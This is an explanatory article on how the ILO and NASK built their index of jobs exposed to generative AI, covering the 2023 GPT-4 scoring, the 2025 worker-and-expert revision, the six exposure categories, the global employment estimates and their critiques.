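# The ILO–NASK index of jobs exposed to generative AI

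## What exposure means and what the ILO measured in 2023

The ILO–NASK index gives the world's occupations scores that estimate how far generative AI could do their work or assist with it. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, and NASK, Poland's National Research Institute, launched the index on 20 May 2025. They found that one job in four worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI. In the ILO's launch press release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, they said those jobs were more likely to be transformed than replaced.

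Three ILO researchers, Pawel Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond, published a first set of exposure scores in 2023. The 2025 index keeps their basic idea of scoring each task in an occupation and then looking at the average and spread of those scores.

### Exposure

Exposure is the extent to which generative AI could technically do or assist with a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. An accountant whose employer forbids chatbots is as exposed as one who uses them all day. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) therefore distinguishes exposure from worker displacement, actual adoption and wage forecasts.

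Exposure alone does not determine whether a job is lost. A firm may leave an exposed task to people because the software costs more than their wages, or it may automate the task, cut its prices and end up hiring. A job with low exposure can also disappear. The ILO research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their trade because offices stopped using typewriters, not because anyone built a robot to align keys and repair ribbons.

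Researchers also differ over how much help from AI should count. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), the source of the best-known scores for the United States, treats a task as directly exposed if a language model can at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task that needs extra software to reach the same saving counts half as much. The ILO's researchers instead scored tasks for "potential automation" on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. A task that a chatbot speeds up threefold, but only under constant supervision, could count in full under the first method and score near the middle of the ILO's scale. Percentages of "exposed" jobs from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

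### Why researchers score tasks

Earlier work often rated whole jobs. In a 2017 study with more than 12,000 citations, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier on those labels to rate the rest. In *AI and jobs* (2025), Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues object that a yes-or-no label hides the variety of tasks within an occupation, and that much of the adjustment to a new technology happens among those tasks.

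Their alternative is the task framework from labour economics, in which a firm assigns each task needed to make its product to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, machines take over some tasks and the rest stay where they were. Economists call it automation when AI does a worker's tasks, and augmentation when it helps the worker do them. Which of the two prevails in an occupation depends on its mix of tasks, which can't be seen from a single judgement about the job title.

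Most researchers who score tasks have taken their list from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. It also includes workers' survey answers about how important and how frequent each task is, so researchers can give more weight to the tasks that take up most of the working day. Few other countries have a database this detailed.

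But O\*NET describes American jobs, and the same title can stand for different work elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of IT developers, whose work may differ substantially between India and the United States. The level of schooling and the share of informal employment matter too. Other countries also classify occupations differently. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a Danish study of chatbot adoption that could include only occupations with a clean match between the American and international systems. They add that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the often offshore labour force behind AI systems.

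The ILO could use another list, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), which sorts all jobs into 10 major groups, such as managers or clerical support workers, and divides these in steps down to 436 detailed occupations, each with a four-digit code. Its official documentation describes between 4 and 14 tasks for nearly every occupation, 3,123 in all. Many national labour force surveys already use the codes, so researchers can apply a score for an ISCO-08 occupation directly to employment statistics without converting from American categories.

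ISCO-08 doesn't record how much time each task takes, so the ILO's researchers gave every task in an occupation equal weight. A clerk's rarest duty therefore counts as much as the most time-consuming one. ISCO-08 also assigns the same tasks to an occupation in every country, even though the work differs between countries. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) found in *Disruption without Dividend?* that workers in developing countries do substantially less non-routine analytical work than workers in richer ones, even within occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. They conclude that uniform scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

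### How the 2023 index worked

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) describe the procedure in detail in *Generative AI and Jobs*, a journal version of the 2023 study. They sent about 25,000 automated requests to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time.

The ILO researchers first checked whether GPT-4 could handle the ISCO-08 classification of occupations. They had it define each occupation, and its definitions largely agreed with the official ones. They also had it list ten typical tasks per occupation, in addition to the ISCO-08 tasks. For each task on both lists, they gave GPT-4 the task's wording, the occupation's code and whether the job was in a high-income or a low-income country. They asked it to score the task's potential for automation with GPT technology from 0 to 1 and to justify the score briefly.

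For primary school teachers, for example, GPT-4 gave preparing lesson plans a score of 0.60, instructing children 0.30 and maintaining discipline 0.15. The justification it generated for the lesson plan score was that the technology can help produce the plans but the teacher's expertise remains important. The score therefore evidently reflects how much the software can assist as well as how much it can automate, although the request mentioned only automation.

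GPT-4 gave higher scores to the tasks it had written, which were more generic than the official ISCO-08 tasks. The researchers therefore based the index on the official tasks, except for the armed forces, for which ISCO-08 lists none. The scores for high-income and low-income countries were so similar that the researchers used only the high-income scores for the whole world.

For each occupation they then calculated the mean of the task scores, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Two rules picked out the clear cases:

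- An occupation has **automation potential** if μ > 0.6 and μ − σ > 0.5.
- An occupation has **augmentation potential** if μ < 0.4 and μ + σ > 0.5.

Both rules use the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, as a threshold. Under the automation rule, the average is high and the scores are close together, so even a task one standard deviation below the average scores above 0.5. GPT-4 could do most of what the worker does in such a job. Under the augmentation rule, the average is low, but the scores vary enough that a task one standard deviation above the average scores over 0.5. For example, a job with four tasks that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. These add up to 0.62, so the job qualifies. AI could take over the last task, but the other three still need a person.

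Many occupations with a low mean and little spread meet neither rule, and the researchers regarded these as not affected. They named the group in between, which generally has a fairly high mean and a wide spread, the "big unknown". AI could do much of the work in these jobs but not all of it, and the researchers did not predict whether the jobs would move towards automation, towards augmentation or into new occupations.

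The last step was to count workers. The ILO had survey data at the four-digit occupational level for 59 countries. For the others, the researchers used the most detailed occupational data each country had and filled in the rest with average shares from countries in the same income group. The resulting estimate covered 189 countries and matched the ILO's employment totals for 2021. The researchers advise reading the global figures as indicating a general trend.

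### What it found

Clerical work was the most exposed major group. GPT-4 scored 24% of clerical tasks above 0.75, which the researchers classed as high exposure, and another 58% between 0.5 and 0.75, or medium exposure. No other major group had more than 4% of its tasks in the high range or more than 25% in the medium range. Clerical work would probably still rank first even if the individual scores contained large errors, because the gap is so wide.

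Rich countries employ more clerks, so more of their jobs have automation potential. These jobs make up 5.5% of employment in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. Augmentation potential differs much less, at 13.4% and 10.4%. Based on these numbers, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond predicted in the original working paper, *Generative AI and jobs* (2023), that the technology would overwhelmingly augment occupations rather than automate them.

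Women were more exposed to automation than men, again because of clerical work. Worldwide, 3.7% of women's jobs and 1.4% of men's had automation potential, and in high-income countries the shares were 7.8% and 2.9%. The researchers worried less about layoffs in poorer countries than about office jobs that might never be created there. Office work has usually expanded as countries grow richer, bringing many women into paid employment. Automation could prevent that.

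The journal version gives the size of the "big unknown" as 16.2% of world employment (553 million workers) in the text but 9.1% (299 million) in a chart. Either figure is far larger than the group with automation potential. The prediction that augmentation would prevail is based on comparing only the two clear groups, so it leaves out a large number of jobs that could affect the answer.

The researchers considered their estimates an upper bound because GPT-4 had learned from a literature that often exaggerates what machines can do, and because their prompts left out labour costs, access to electricity and the quality of internet connections.

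### What the revision had to fix

All the scores came from GPT-4, which was rating its own abilities. To test its consistency, the researchers had it score five randomly chosen tasks 100 times each, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.05. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06, for instance, and verifying financial documents 0.73. They also had it rate more than 7,500 job titles directly, and these ratings agreed closely with the averages from the tasks. Both tests measure only GPT-4's consistency, so they can't show whether its scores were right. For evidence that the scores were sensible, the researchers relied on their own review of the 3,123 task scores and on the finding of Eloundou and colleagues that GPT-4 and human experts largely agreed about American tasks.

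Later work on American data suggests that another model might have produced a different index. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yin and others, who applied the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* with three newer models and obtained average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that even a single model's labels can vary. When they changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, more than 20% of the labels changed. Their models had to choose between a few fixed categories, where a small shift can move a task from one to the next, so the result does not apply directly to the ILO's finer scale. It still suggests that five tasks were a weak basis for trusting the scores of the other three thousand.

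The ILO says in a footnote to its brief that the 2023 index relied mainly on GPT-4, with limited direct involvement of workers or expert panels. A language model's information about jobs comes from text, and much of what makes someone competent at a job is never written down. But workers may also misjudge what the technology can do, out of fear or lack of experience with it. The 2025 team therefore combined a survey of workers with expert review and AI scoring.

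The "big unknown" was a different problem, since better scores alone would not have removed it. The two rules cover only the ends of the range, so a job with a mean score of 0.5 fits neither. Gmyrek and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that the revised index replaces the two-way split with graded bands of exposure, so that the scale also includes the jobs in the middle.

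## How workers, experts and a language model scored the tasks

For the 2025 index, the team took tasks from Poland's classification of occupations, asked workers how far generative AI could automate each one, and had experts review the answers. The team then used the results to build an AI assistant that scored the official ISCO-08 tasks.

### The Polish task list

ISCO-08's short task lists give raters little information. Poland's six-digit classification divides jobs more finely and lists 29,753 tasks, more than nine times as many as ISCO-08. Gmyrek and colleagues point out in *Disruption without Dividend?* that Polish officials update the classification regularly and that its codes map directly onto ISCO-08.

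British data show how much a fuller description can change a score. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, had eight language models score the tasks in 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts, on a scale from 0 to 1 much like the ILO's. The 2,818 adverts for economists averaged 0.39, while ISCO-08's 12 tasks for the same occupation averaged 0.61. For lawyers the two figures were almost the same (0.36 and 0.38), so a short official list doesn't inflate every score. The Polish list can only partly solve this problem, because the final index still consists of scores for ISCO-08's own tasks.

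The drawback is that the new tasks all come from one country, Poland. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 scores to compare 141 countries and found that subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for about 69% of Burundi's total exposure. Few people in a Polish survey are likely to know that kind of work first-hand.

### What the workers rated

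The team took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks and surveyed 1,640 people from all the major occupational groups. The respondents gave 52,558 ratings, about 32 per person and 18 per task. In their 2025 working paper, Gmyrek and colleagues describe the ratings as perceptions of each task's potential for automation.

The argument for asking workers is that they know what a task involves in practice. Checking an invoice may take a minute or three phone calls to a supplier, and a clerk knows which is more common. But people probably rated mostly tasks from outside their own occupation. If the sample was spread evenly over ISCO-08's 436 occupations, each occupation supplied only six or seven tasks, so someone who rated 32 must have rated many from other occupations, though perhaps related ones.

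Many of the raters probably had little experience of the technology. In an ILO interview, *Generative AI at work*, Pawel Gmyrek said that only 16.7% of workers in a nationally representative Polish survey in late 2024 had used generative AI in the past week. He said experienced users tended to focus on practical applications, while occasional users worried more about broad dangers such as a loss of creativity. One person can hold both attitudes. NASK's *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (2025), a companion report on the Polish labour market, quotes a man working on a machine that uses AI to spot defects in blueberries, who said he was also a fan of *The Terminator* and kept that image at the back of his mind.

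Averaging 18 ratings per task evens out individual quirks like these. It can't correct a misconception that most of the raters share.

### The expert rounds

The team then consulted a smaller group of international experts through a survey and several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, and compared their views with the workers' ratings. In a Delphi exercise, participants give their judgements, see how the rest of the group answered and revise their own answers. The working paper's abstract doesn't give the number of experts or rounds, or how much the experts disagreed with the workers. Murugan and colleagues call the outcome "expert-adjusted", so the experts evidently changed some scores.

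Experts can correct the scores of workers who have never used a chatbot, but they also make mistakes. The ILO warns in its February 2026 brief that experts may be too optimistic about AI's progress. It also notes that the experts in Frey and Osborne's 2017 study made the opposite mistake, assuming that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine cognitive tasks.

Experts also disagree with one another. Ledingham and colleagues asked 15 specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service to score the same 71 tasks independently, using the same instructions as the language models. Their agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. But when the researchers repeatedly split the specialists into groups of eight and seven, the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.89, which supports using a panel rather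 than a single expert. In a Delphi exercise, though, participants see each other's answers, and some may move towards the group to avoid standing out.

### From the sample to ISCO-08

People had rated less than a tenth of the Polish tasks, and the team still needed scores for the ISCO-08 tasks. So it gathered the results into a repository of knowledge about task automation and used this to develop an AI assistant that predicts those scores.

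Accounts of the AI assistant differ. Murugan and colleagues write that the team trained a model on the adjusted ratings. The European University Institute's short summary, *ILO Working Paper*, describes several AI tools that extended the human ratings and acted as "impartial arbiters" between workers and experts. The People Space's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* names GPT-4o and Gemini among the models. If these models did arbitrate, they influenced whose judgement counted as well as filling in missing scores.

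The main improvement over 2023 is that human ratings anchor the assistant's scores, whereas GPT-4 had no external reference for what a score of 0.6 meant. Ledingham and colleagues found that such reference points strongly affect scores. When they removed the numeric bands that divided up the scale in their instructions, scores fell by 13% on average, and the distribution of scores shifted 27 times as far as it did when they reran the same instructions.

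The assistant may still mis-score tasks that differ from the 2,861 in the sample. The best check would be to compare its predictions with human ratings for tasks it had not seen, but the abstract reports no such figure. Other researchers can at least inspect the scores for both the Polish and the ISCO-08 occupations, which Gmyrek has put online.

### Does combining sources help?

The ILO has published both a critique of these methods and a defence of the index. Three ILO researchers and two academics, none of them an author of the index, wrote the February 2026 brief. They argue that workers' ratings tend to reflect the perceived risk of automation rather than what the technology can objectively do, and that language models' scores may overstate what the models can do or be inaccurate for tasks that require physical skill. They cite the 2025 index as an example of both approaches. But they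 recommend using model-based scores alongside other data and external validation, which is roughly what the 2025 team did.

A month later, Gmyrek and colleagues defended the index in *Disruption without Dividend?*. They prefer it to the alternatives because it combines a worker survey, expert validation and AI modelling, uses task data from outside the United States, and records how much exposure varies within an occupation. Gmyrek is the lead author of both the index and this paper, so the defence is not independent.

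The paper cites a 2025 review of twelve exposure studies by Nurski and others at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Scores varied widely depending on the task data, how researchers measured AI's capabilities and how they linked the two. But the studies of generative AI agreed that clerical, professional and managerial jobs were among the most exposed. The reviewers criticised most of the twelve studies for relying on American data and fixed job descriptions. They covered the ILO's 2023 index but not its successor, so their review supports the aims of the revision but does not show that it achieved them. The new index does not rely on American data, but it still uses fixed job descriptions, in the form of ISCO-08's task lists.

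Whether several sources give a better score than one depends on the errors they make. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, express a language model's rating of a task as a sum, which in simplified form is:

rating = T + b + δ + u

Here T is the task's true exposure, b is an error that all raters share, δ is a particular rater's tendency to score high or low, and u is the remaining error, including chance variation. Averaging over many raters shrinks δ and u but not b.

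Workers may misjudge a task because they fear a new tool, and a language model may misjudge it because of its poor knowledge of physical work. These errors have different causes, so combining the two sources can reduce both. But workers and experts have followed much of the same public discussion of AI that language models are trained on. If that discussion exaggerates what AI can do, all three may score a task too high, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the score.

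### What happens when the model changes

Several research teams have tested how much scores depend on the language model that produces them. Their results indicate how large the problem can be, but they tested American, British and Chinese measures and did not measure its size in the ILO–NASK index.

Henseke and colleagues had nine models estimate how likely generative AI was to save at least a quarter of the time spent on each of 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. The researchers weighted these estimates by how important workers said each activity was in their jobs. The models ranked the work in a similar order, with pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. These differences in level matter more than the similar ranking for an estimate such as "one job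 in four", which depends on where scores fall relative to fixed cut-offs.

Ledingham and colleagues used a definition closer to the ILO's, the share of a task's content that current AI could perform. They too found that their eight models agreed more on how to rank the tasks than on the scores themselves. The models disagreed most about administrative and clerical tasks, mostly in junior jobs. About half the models scored these tasks near zero and the other half scored them high, typically because they differed on whether the work needed a person to be physically involved. The ILO's most exposed group therefore includes work for which the choice of model can matter most. Workers' ratings should help here, because clerks know whether their tasks require someone to handle paper documents.

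*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), the American study by Yin, Vu and Persico that produced the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure, found less stable scores. Agreement between its models fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and the models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 placed them much lower. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin asks researchers to publish a range of estimates rather than a single number. She gives 14% to 51% as the range for the share of occupations with high exposure, but the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure fits the university's version.

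Yin and her co-authors used the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*, which requires a model to choose one category for each task. This may explain part of the difference from the British results. When Henseke and colleagues tried that rubric, its ratings had an agreement of only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under their own method, lower than the agreement between any two of their nine models. The ILO's continuous scale may be more robust because it doesn't force a choice between categories, though none of these teams tested it.

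Comparing models with human experts doesn't always show which model to trust. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) gives exposure scores for aircraft and marine technicians of 0.09 from GPT-4 and 0.62 from GLM, a Chinese model. The experts' score was 0.37, about halfway between the two. These were early models, but their disagreement shows why it matters whether a team uses one model or several. In the British test, averaging all nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96.

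### Which scores changed after 2023

Clerical jobs remained the most exposed in 2025. Gmyrek names data entry clerks, typists, accounting and bookkeeping clerks, and administrative secretaries, but he adds that many clerical tasks are harder to automate in practice than in theory. Exposure rose in more specialised digital jobs, such as financial analysts, investment advisers, application programmers, and web and multimedia developers. The ILO attributes the increases in media, software and finance jobs to the growing abilities of generative AI.

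Better models could plausibly explain the increase, but the team also changed its task data and raters between the two editions, so some of the increase could come from the new method. Ledingham and colleagues rescored the tasks in 10,000 job adverts with older versions of two of their models and got scores about 0.1 lower. A newer model can therefore raise exposure scores even when the tasks and instructions stay the same, either because its ratings reflect real progress in AI or because they are more generous.

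The pattern of the changes is somewhat better evidence than their size. A rater that had only become more generous would probably have raised scores across most occupations, but the increases the ILO singles out are in highly digital jobs. This isn't conclusive, because the older and newer models in the British test also ranked jobs differently. Their scores for whole jobs correlated at only 0.54 for one pair of versions and 0.36 for the other.

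## How task scores become one job in four

To turn scores for 436 occupations into a share of the world's jobs, the ILO–NASK team sorted the occupations into six categories, four of which count as exposed. It then used employment surveys to work out how many people hold jobs in each category.

### The six categories

The index assigns each occupation to a category using the mean and standard deviation of its task scores. An invented example shows why the mean isn't enough. Job A has four tasks that all score 0.5, and job B has four that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for job A and about 0.35 for job B. In job A, AI could help with every task but finish none of them. In job B, it could do most of two tasks and very little of the other two, so the worker might hand over half the job and spend the time saved on the rest.

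The ILO describes the categories in an online explainer, *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*:

| Category | Average exposure | Spread of task scores | What this means for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Low | Low | AI barely affects most tasks |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Moderate | AI could do part of some tasks |
| Gradient 1 | Low | High | AI could do a few tasks, but the job depends mainly on others |
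| Gradient 2 | Moderate | High | Some tasks are exposed and others are not |
| Gradient 3 | Significant | High | AI could do much of the work, though some tasks remain less exposed |
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low | AI could do most of the tasks |

Neither the explainer nor the 2026 paper by Gmyrek and colleagues gives numeric cut-offs. Job B fits the description of Gradient 2. Job A fits none of the six categories, because none combines a moderate average with a low spread. The actual rules must therefore be more detailed than the descriptions.

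The "one job in four" figure depends most on the boundary between minimal exposure and Gradient 1. Occupations on both sides have low average exposure and differ only in how much their task scores vary. A few high-scoring tasks can therefore make an occupation count as exposed even if AI can do little of the job overall.

Gradient 4 consists mostly of clerical jobs and specialised digital ones, such as finance and insurance agents. Public relations specialists, office managers and psychologists are in Gradients 1 and 2, where analysis and dealing with people are the core of the work. Many drivers and sales workers are in Gradient 1.

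### Counting the workers

The ILO applied the categories to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries. A country's exposed share is the number of people working in Gradients 1 to 4 divided by total employment. Worldwide, the share is about 25%. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), a summary for a European Union website on digital skills, gives the share in Gradient 4 alone as 3.3%. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) reports similar figures for Southeast Asia, where 22.9% of employment is exposed and 3.3% has the highest exposure.

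The one-in-four figure counts everyone in an exposed occupation as one exposed job, whether AI could do most of the tasks or only a few, so it doesn't measure the share of the world's work that AI could do. Murugan and colleagues instead averaged the ILO–NASK scores directly, weighting each occupation by its employment. National averages ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, a ratio of 2.6. The categories produce a wider gap, about three to one between high-income and low-income countries, even though grouping countries by income averages out the extremes. This is probably because the categories in effect round a farmer's small score down to zero and a shop assistant's score up to one, while an average uses the actual scores.

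Richer countries have a larger share of jobs exposed to generative AI. In the ILO's global model, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues (2026), the share is 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income, 20% in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income countries. This is mainly because people in richer and poorer countries do different jobs. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Murugan and colleagues found that the share of workers in these white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91% of the variation in average exposure between countries. The gap is much smaller among people with similar schooling. Among college graduates, 32.5% work in exposed occupations in low-income countries, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries.

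The figure for low-income countries is also the least certain. When Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same index to a different set of surveys in 2026, they got about 32% for high-income countries, close to the earlier 34%, but about 15% for low-income countries instead of 11%. They had detailed individual data for only 50 countries. For many of the others, they used the exposure values of a similar country, chosen by comparing occupations, internet use, region, income and population. Their sample of 135 countries covers 67% of world employment and leaves out China.

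Women hold far more of the jobs in Gradient 4, the top category. In high-income countries, it accounts for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to the ILO. Worldwide, 4.7% of employed women are in Gradient 4 and another 5.7% in Gradient 3. UN News (2025) reported that the gap between the sexes is widest in Europe and Central Asia, where many women do clerical work.

Murugan and colleagues found that women had higher average exposure scores than men in 126 of 138 countries. The gap is especially wide in the Philippines, where the averages are 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions, because more of the women there work on farms or in household businesses. A low average score for women can therefore mean that few of them have office jobs.

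### Why 25% does not show growth since 2023

The 2023 study put 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries in its automation group and 13.4% in its augmentation group, for a total of 18.9%. The later figure of 34% does not necessarily mean that exposure nearly doubled in two years.

But the 18.9% leaves out jobs in the "big unknown". The gradients include such jobs, so the total would have risen even if every task score had stayed the same.

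In low-income countries, the two 2023 groups add up to 10.8%, close to the 2025 figure of 11%. Perhaps the "big unknown" contained mostly office jobs, which are scarce in poor countries. We can't tell from the totals alone, because the team also changed the task data and the raters. Measuring real growth would require applying the 2023 rules to the 2025 scores, or sorting the 2023 scores into the new gradients.

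### Transformation or replacement

When the ILO presented the index, it said that jobs will most likely be transformed rather than replaced, because nearly every occupation includes some tasks that need a person. According to the ILO explainer, automation is limited in Gradients 1 to 3, which leaves only Gradient 4 jobs as clear candidates for replacement. These make up 3.3% of all jobs, or about one in eight exposed jobs.

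In March 2026, Gmyrek and colleagues set a lower threshold for automation risk. They treat Gradients 1 and 2, about 17% of world employment, as leaning towards augmentation, and Gradients 3 and 4, about 8%, as facing higher automation risks. That puts nearly one exposed job in three at higher risk of automation. The ILO has therefore published two different estimates of this share using the same categories. The explainer is ambiguous about Gradient 3, since it also describes the automation potential of these jobs as growing.

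The choice of line matters most in rich countries. With Gradient 4 alone, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are at risk in those countries. With Gradient 3 included, the 2026 paper gives 17% and about 11%. The men's share roughly triples, although the comparison is imprecise because the two pairs of figures come from different samples of countries. Women still face more risk, but it looks less specific to them. Computing and business professionals, who are in Gradients 3 and 4, may account for part of the change.

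A stricter test gives a smaller number. Việt Nam News' *GenAI could transform millions of jobs in Việt Nam* covers an ILO brief that counted jobs whose tasks are both highly susceptible to AI and standardised enough to automate. About one million Vietnamese workers, under 2% of the workforce, hold such jobs, compared with 11.5 million in exposed occupations.

Most exposed jobs fall on the augmentation side under any of these definitions. But this alone doesn't show that workers will keep transformed jobs. Suppose an office has ten clerks and AI starts doing half of each clerk's tasks. Every clerk's job still needs a person, so the index would count ten jobs as open to transformation. But the office might need only five clerks, unless cheaper paperwork increases demand for it. We can't tell from task scores which will happen, because they contain no information about demand.

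Some evidence supports taking the spread of scores into account. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study of American data by Hampole and others, who found that labour demand falls as the average exposure of workers' tasks rises, but increases when exposure varies more between tasks. That justifies using both the average and the spread, but not any particular boundary between Gradient 2 and Gradient 3.

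### Corrections for poorer countries

A worker without an internet connection can't use a chatbot, however exposed the job is. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but Gmyrek and colleagues found that only about 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access. That leaves 1.2% of workers both exposed and online. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online.

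The researchers took data on internet access from household and skills surveys where these recorded it. For 18 countries without such data, they predicted access from workers' age, sex, education and occupation and from national figures such as electricity access. In the countries they studied, people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2, or 15%. The true figure is probably higher, since many of the poorest countries have no good data.

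Workers in the jobs most open to automation are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates work in Gradients 3 and 4, and 72% of those workers are online. Poor countries could therefore lose some of their better office jobs before most other workers gain anything from the technology.

These figures measure internet access at home or in daily life, not at work. A clerk with no connection at home may have one at the office. Mali's survey also dates from 2021, so its 1.2% figure is better evidence of a large gap than of how many workers there could use AI today.

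The paper's other correction accounts for people in poorer countries doing less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer ones. Using the skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues estimated how exposure scores vary with a job's computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analysis and non-routine dealings with people. They then used this relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell far down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

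The direction of this correction is more convincing than its size. The surveys for most of the developing countries covered only towns and cities and dated from 2012 to 2016. Their questions also differed from those in richer countries' surveys, so the researchers used answers about computer use to estimate the other kinds of work. If office workers in poor countries have since started using computers, the correction may now be too large. The researchers also left the occupations in their original gradients, so there is no corrected version of the 11% or the 25%.

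Counting only a country's own jobs can also understate how much it depends on exposed work. Remittances from Russia, which is highly exposed, amount to 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. When Murugan and colleagues took this income into account, Tajikistan moved from below-average to above-average exposure, although its own jobs, such as farming, were no more exposed than before.

### In what sense the share is an upper limit

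The ILO calls its percentages an upper threshold, the share of employment that AI could affect if employers fully adopted it. Poor infrastructure, high costs and a lack of digital skills will keep the actual share lower. But the threshold applies only to the technology as the raters judged it for the 2025 index. Lund and colleagues describe such exposure scores as fixed snapshots that researchers and officials keep using after the technology has changed.

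Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, measured how far scores move when AI improves. They split 19,281 American job tasks into about 99,000 smaller steps and had three language models rate each step for four stages of AI. For every step, the models estimated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the step without a person, and whether people kept an advantage. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100:

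| Stage of AI | Mean exposure of occupations |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | 12 |
| Chatbots | 27 |
| Reasoning models | 36 |
| AI agents | 45 |

The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. Dominski and colleagues say agents were released in May 2025, the same month as the ILO–NASK index, and became widely used at work in January 2026. The index therefore probably captures little of what agents can do.

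The same models rated the same steps at every stage, so neither a new task list nor a more generous rater can explain the increase. However, the models based their ratings on written descriptions of each stage, not on observed AI performance, and the ratings differed most on how much agents add. The results can't be converted into a new figure for the ILO's index, which uses different tasks and a different scale, but they make it hard to treat 25% as a lasting maximum.

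A rise in scores can also have an outsized effect on a headcount, because an occupation's whole workforce crosses a cut-off at once. Mouchel and colleagues counted American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. They kept the tasks and ratings the same but varied how much credit a task received if AI could speed it up only with software that nobody had built yet. In the version of their index that they calibrated to actual use of the chatbot Claude, the count rose from 8.6 million with no credit to 45.0 million with full credit. With the older scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, it rose from 10.5 million at a quarter of full credit to 36.2 million at half.

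A different rubric may make the scores more consistent between raters. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three recent models gave American occupations average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Yin, Vu and Persico found a much wider range, from 14% to 51%, with the older rubric. Even when raters agree more closely, a small change in score can still push a large occupation over a cut-off.

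Better AI would affect some jobs more than others. In the American study, the scores of dishwashers and roofers rose by less than 10 points from the first stage to the last, while those of computer programmers rose by 65. The exposed share would probably grow slowly in countries where most people do manual work. In office-based economies, many of the affected jobs already count as exposed, so much of the change would be jobs moving into higher gradients.

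Such moves would weaken the case for transformation, which depends on AI being unable to do some tasks in most jobs. If a better model raised job B's two lowest scores from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.7, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the standard deviation would fall from 0.35 to about 0.11. The job would then look much more like Gradient 4 than Gradient 2. Dominski and colleagues found a shift in this direction when agents arrived, with the largest rise in the rating for finishing work without a person.

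## What has happened to exposed jobs

By late 2026, ChatGPT and similar tools had been available to workers for about four years, long enough to compare exposure scores with what has happened in those jobs. If the scores accurately measure what AI can do, people should use it more in jobs with high scores. We need separate evidence to tell whether exposed jobs have lost workers or pay, because an occupation can use AI heavily and keep growing.

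### Where people use AI

Murugan and colleagues compared their national averages of the ILO–NASK scores with usage figures from three AI companies. Countries with higher exposure used AI more on every measure. Exposure accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 81% in their ranking by ChatGPT use, and 61% in Microsoft's estimate of how many working-age people use any generative AI tool. In the fitted model, a country with an average score 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per person. A difference of 0.10 is large, since national averages span only 0.23, from Burundi to Luxembourg.

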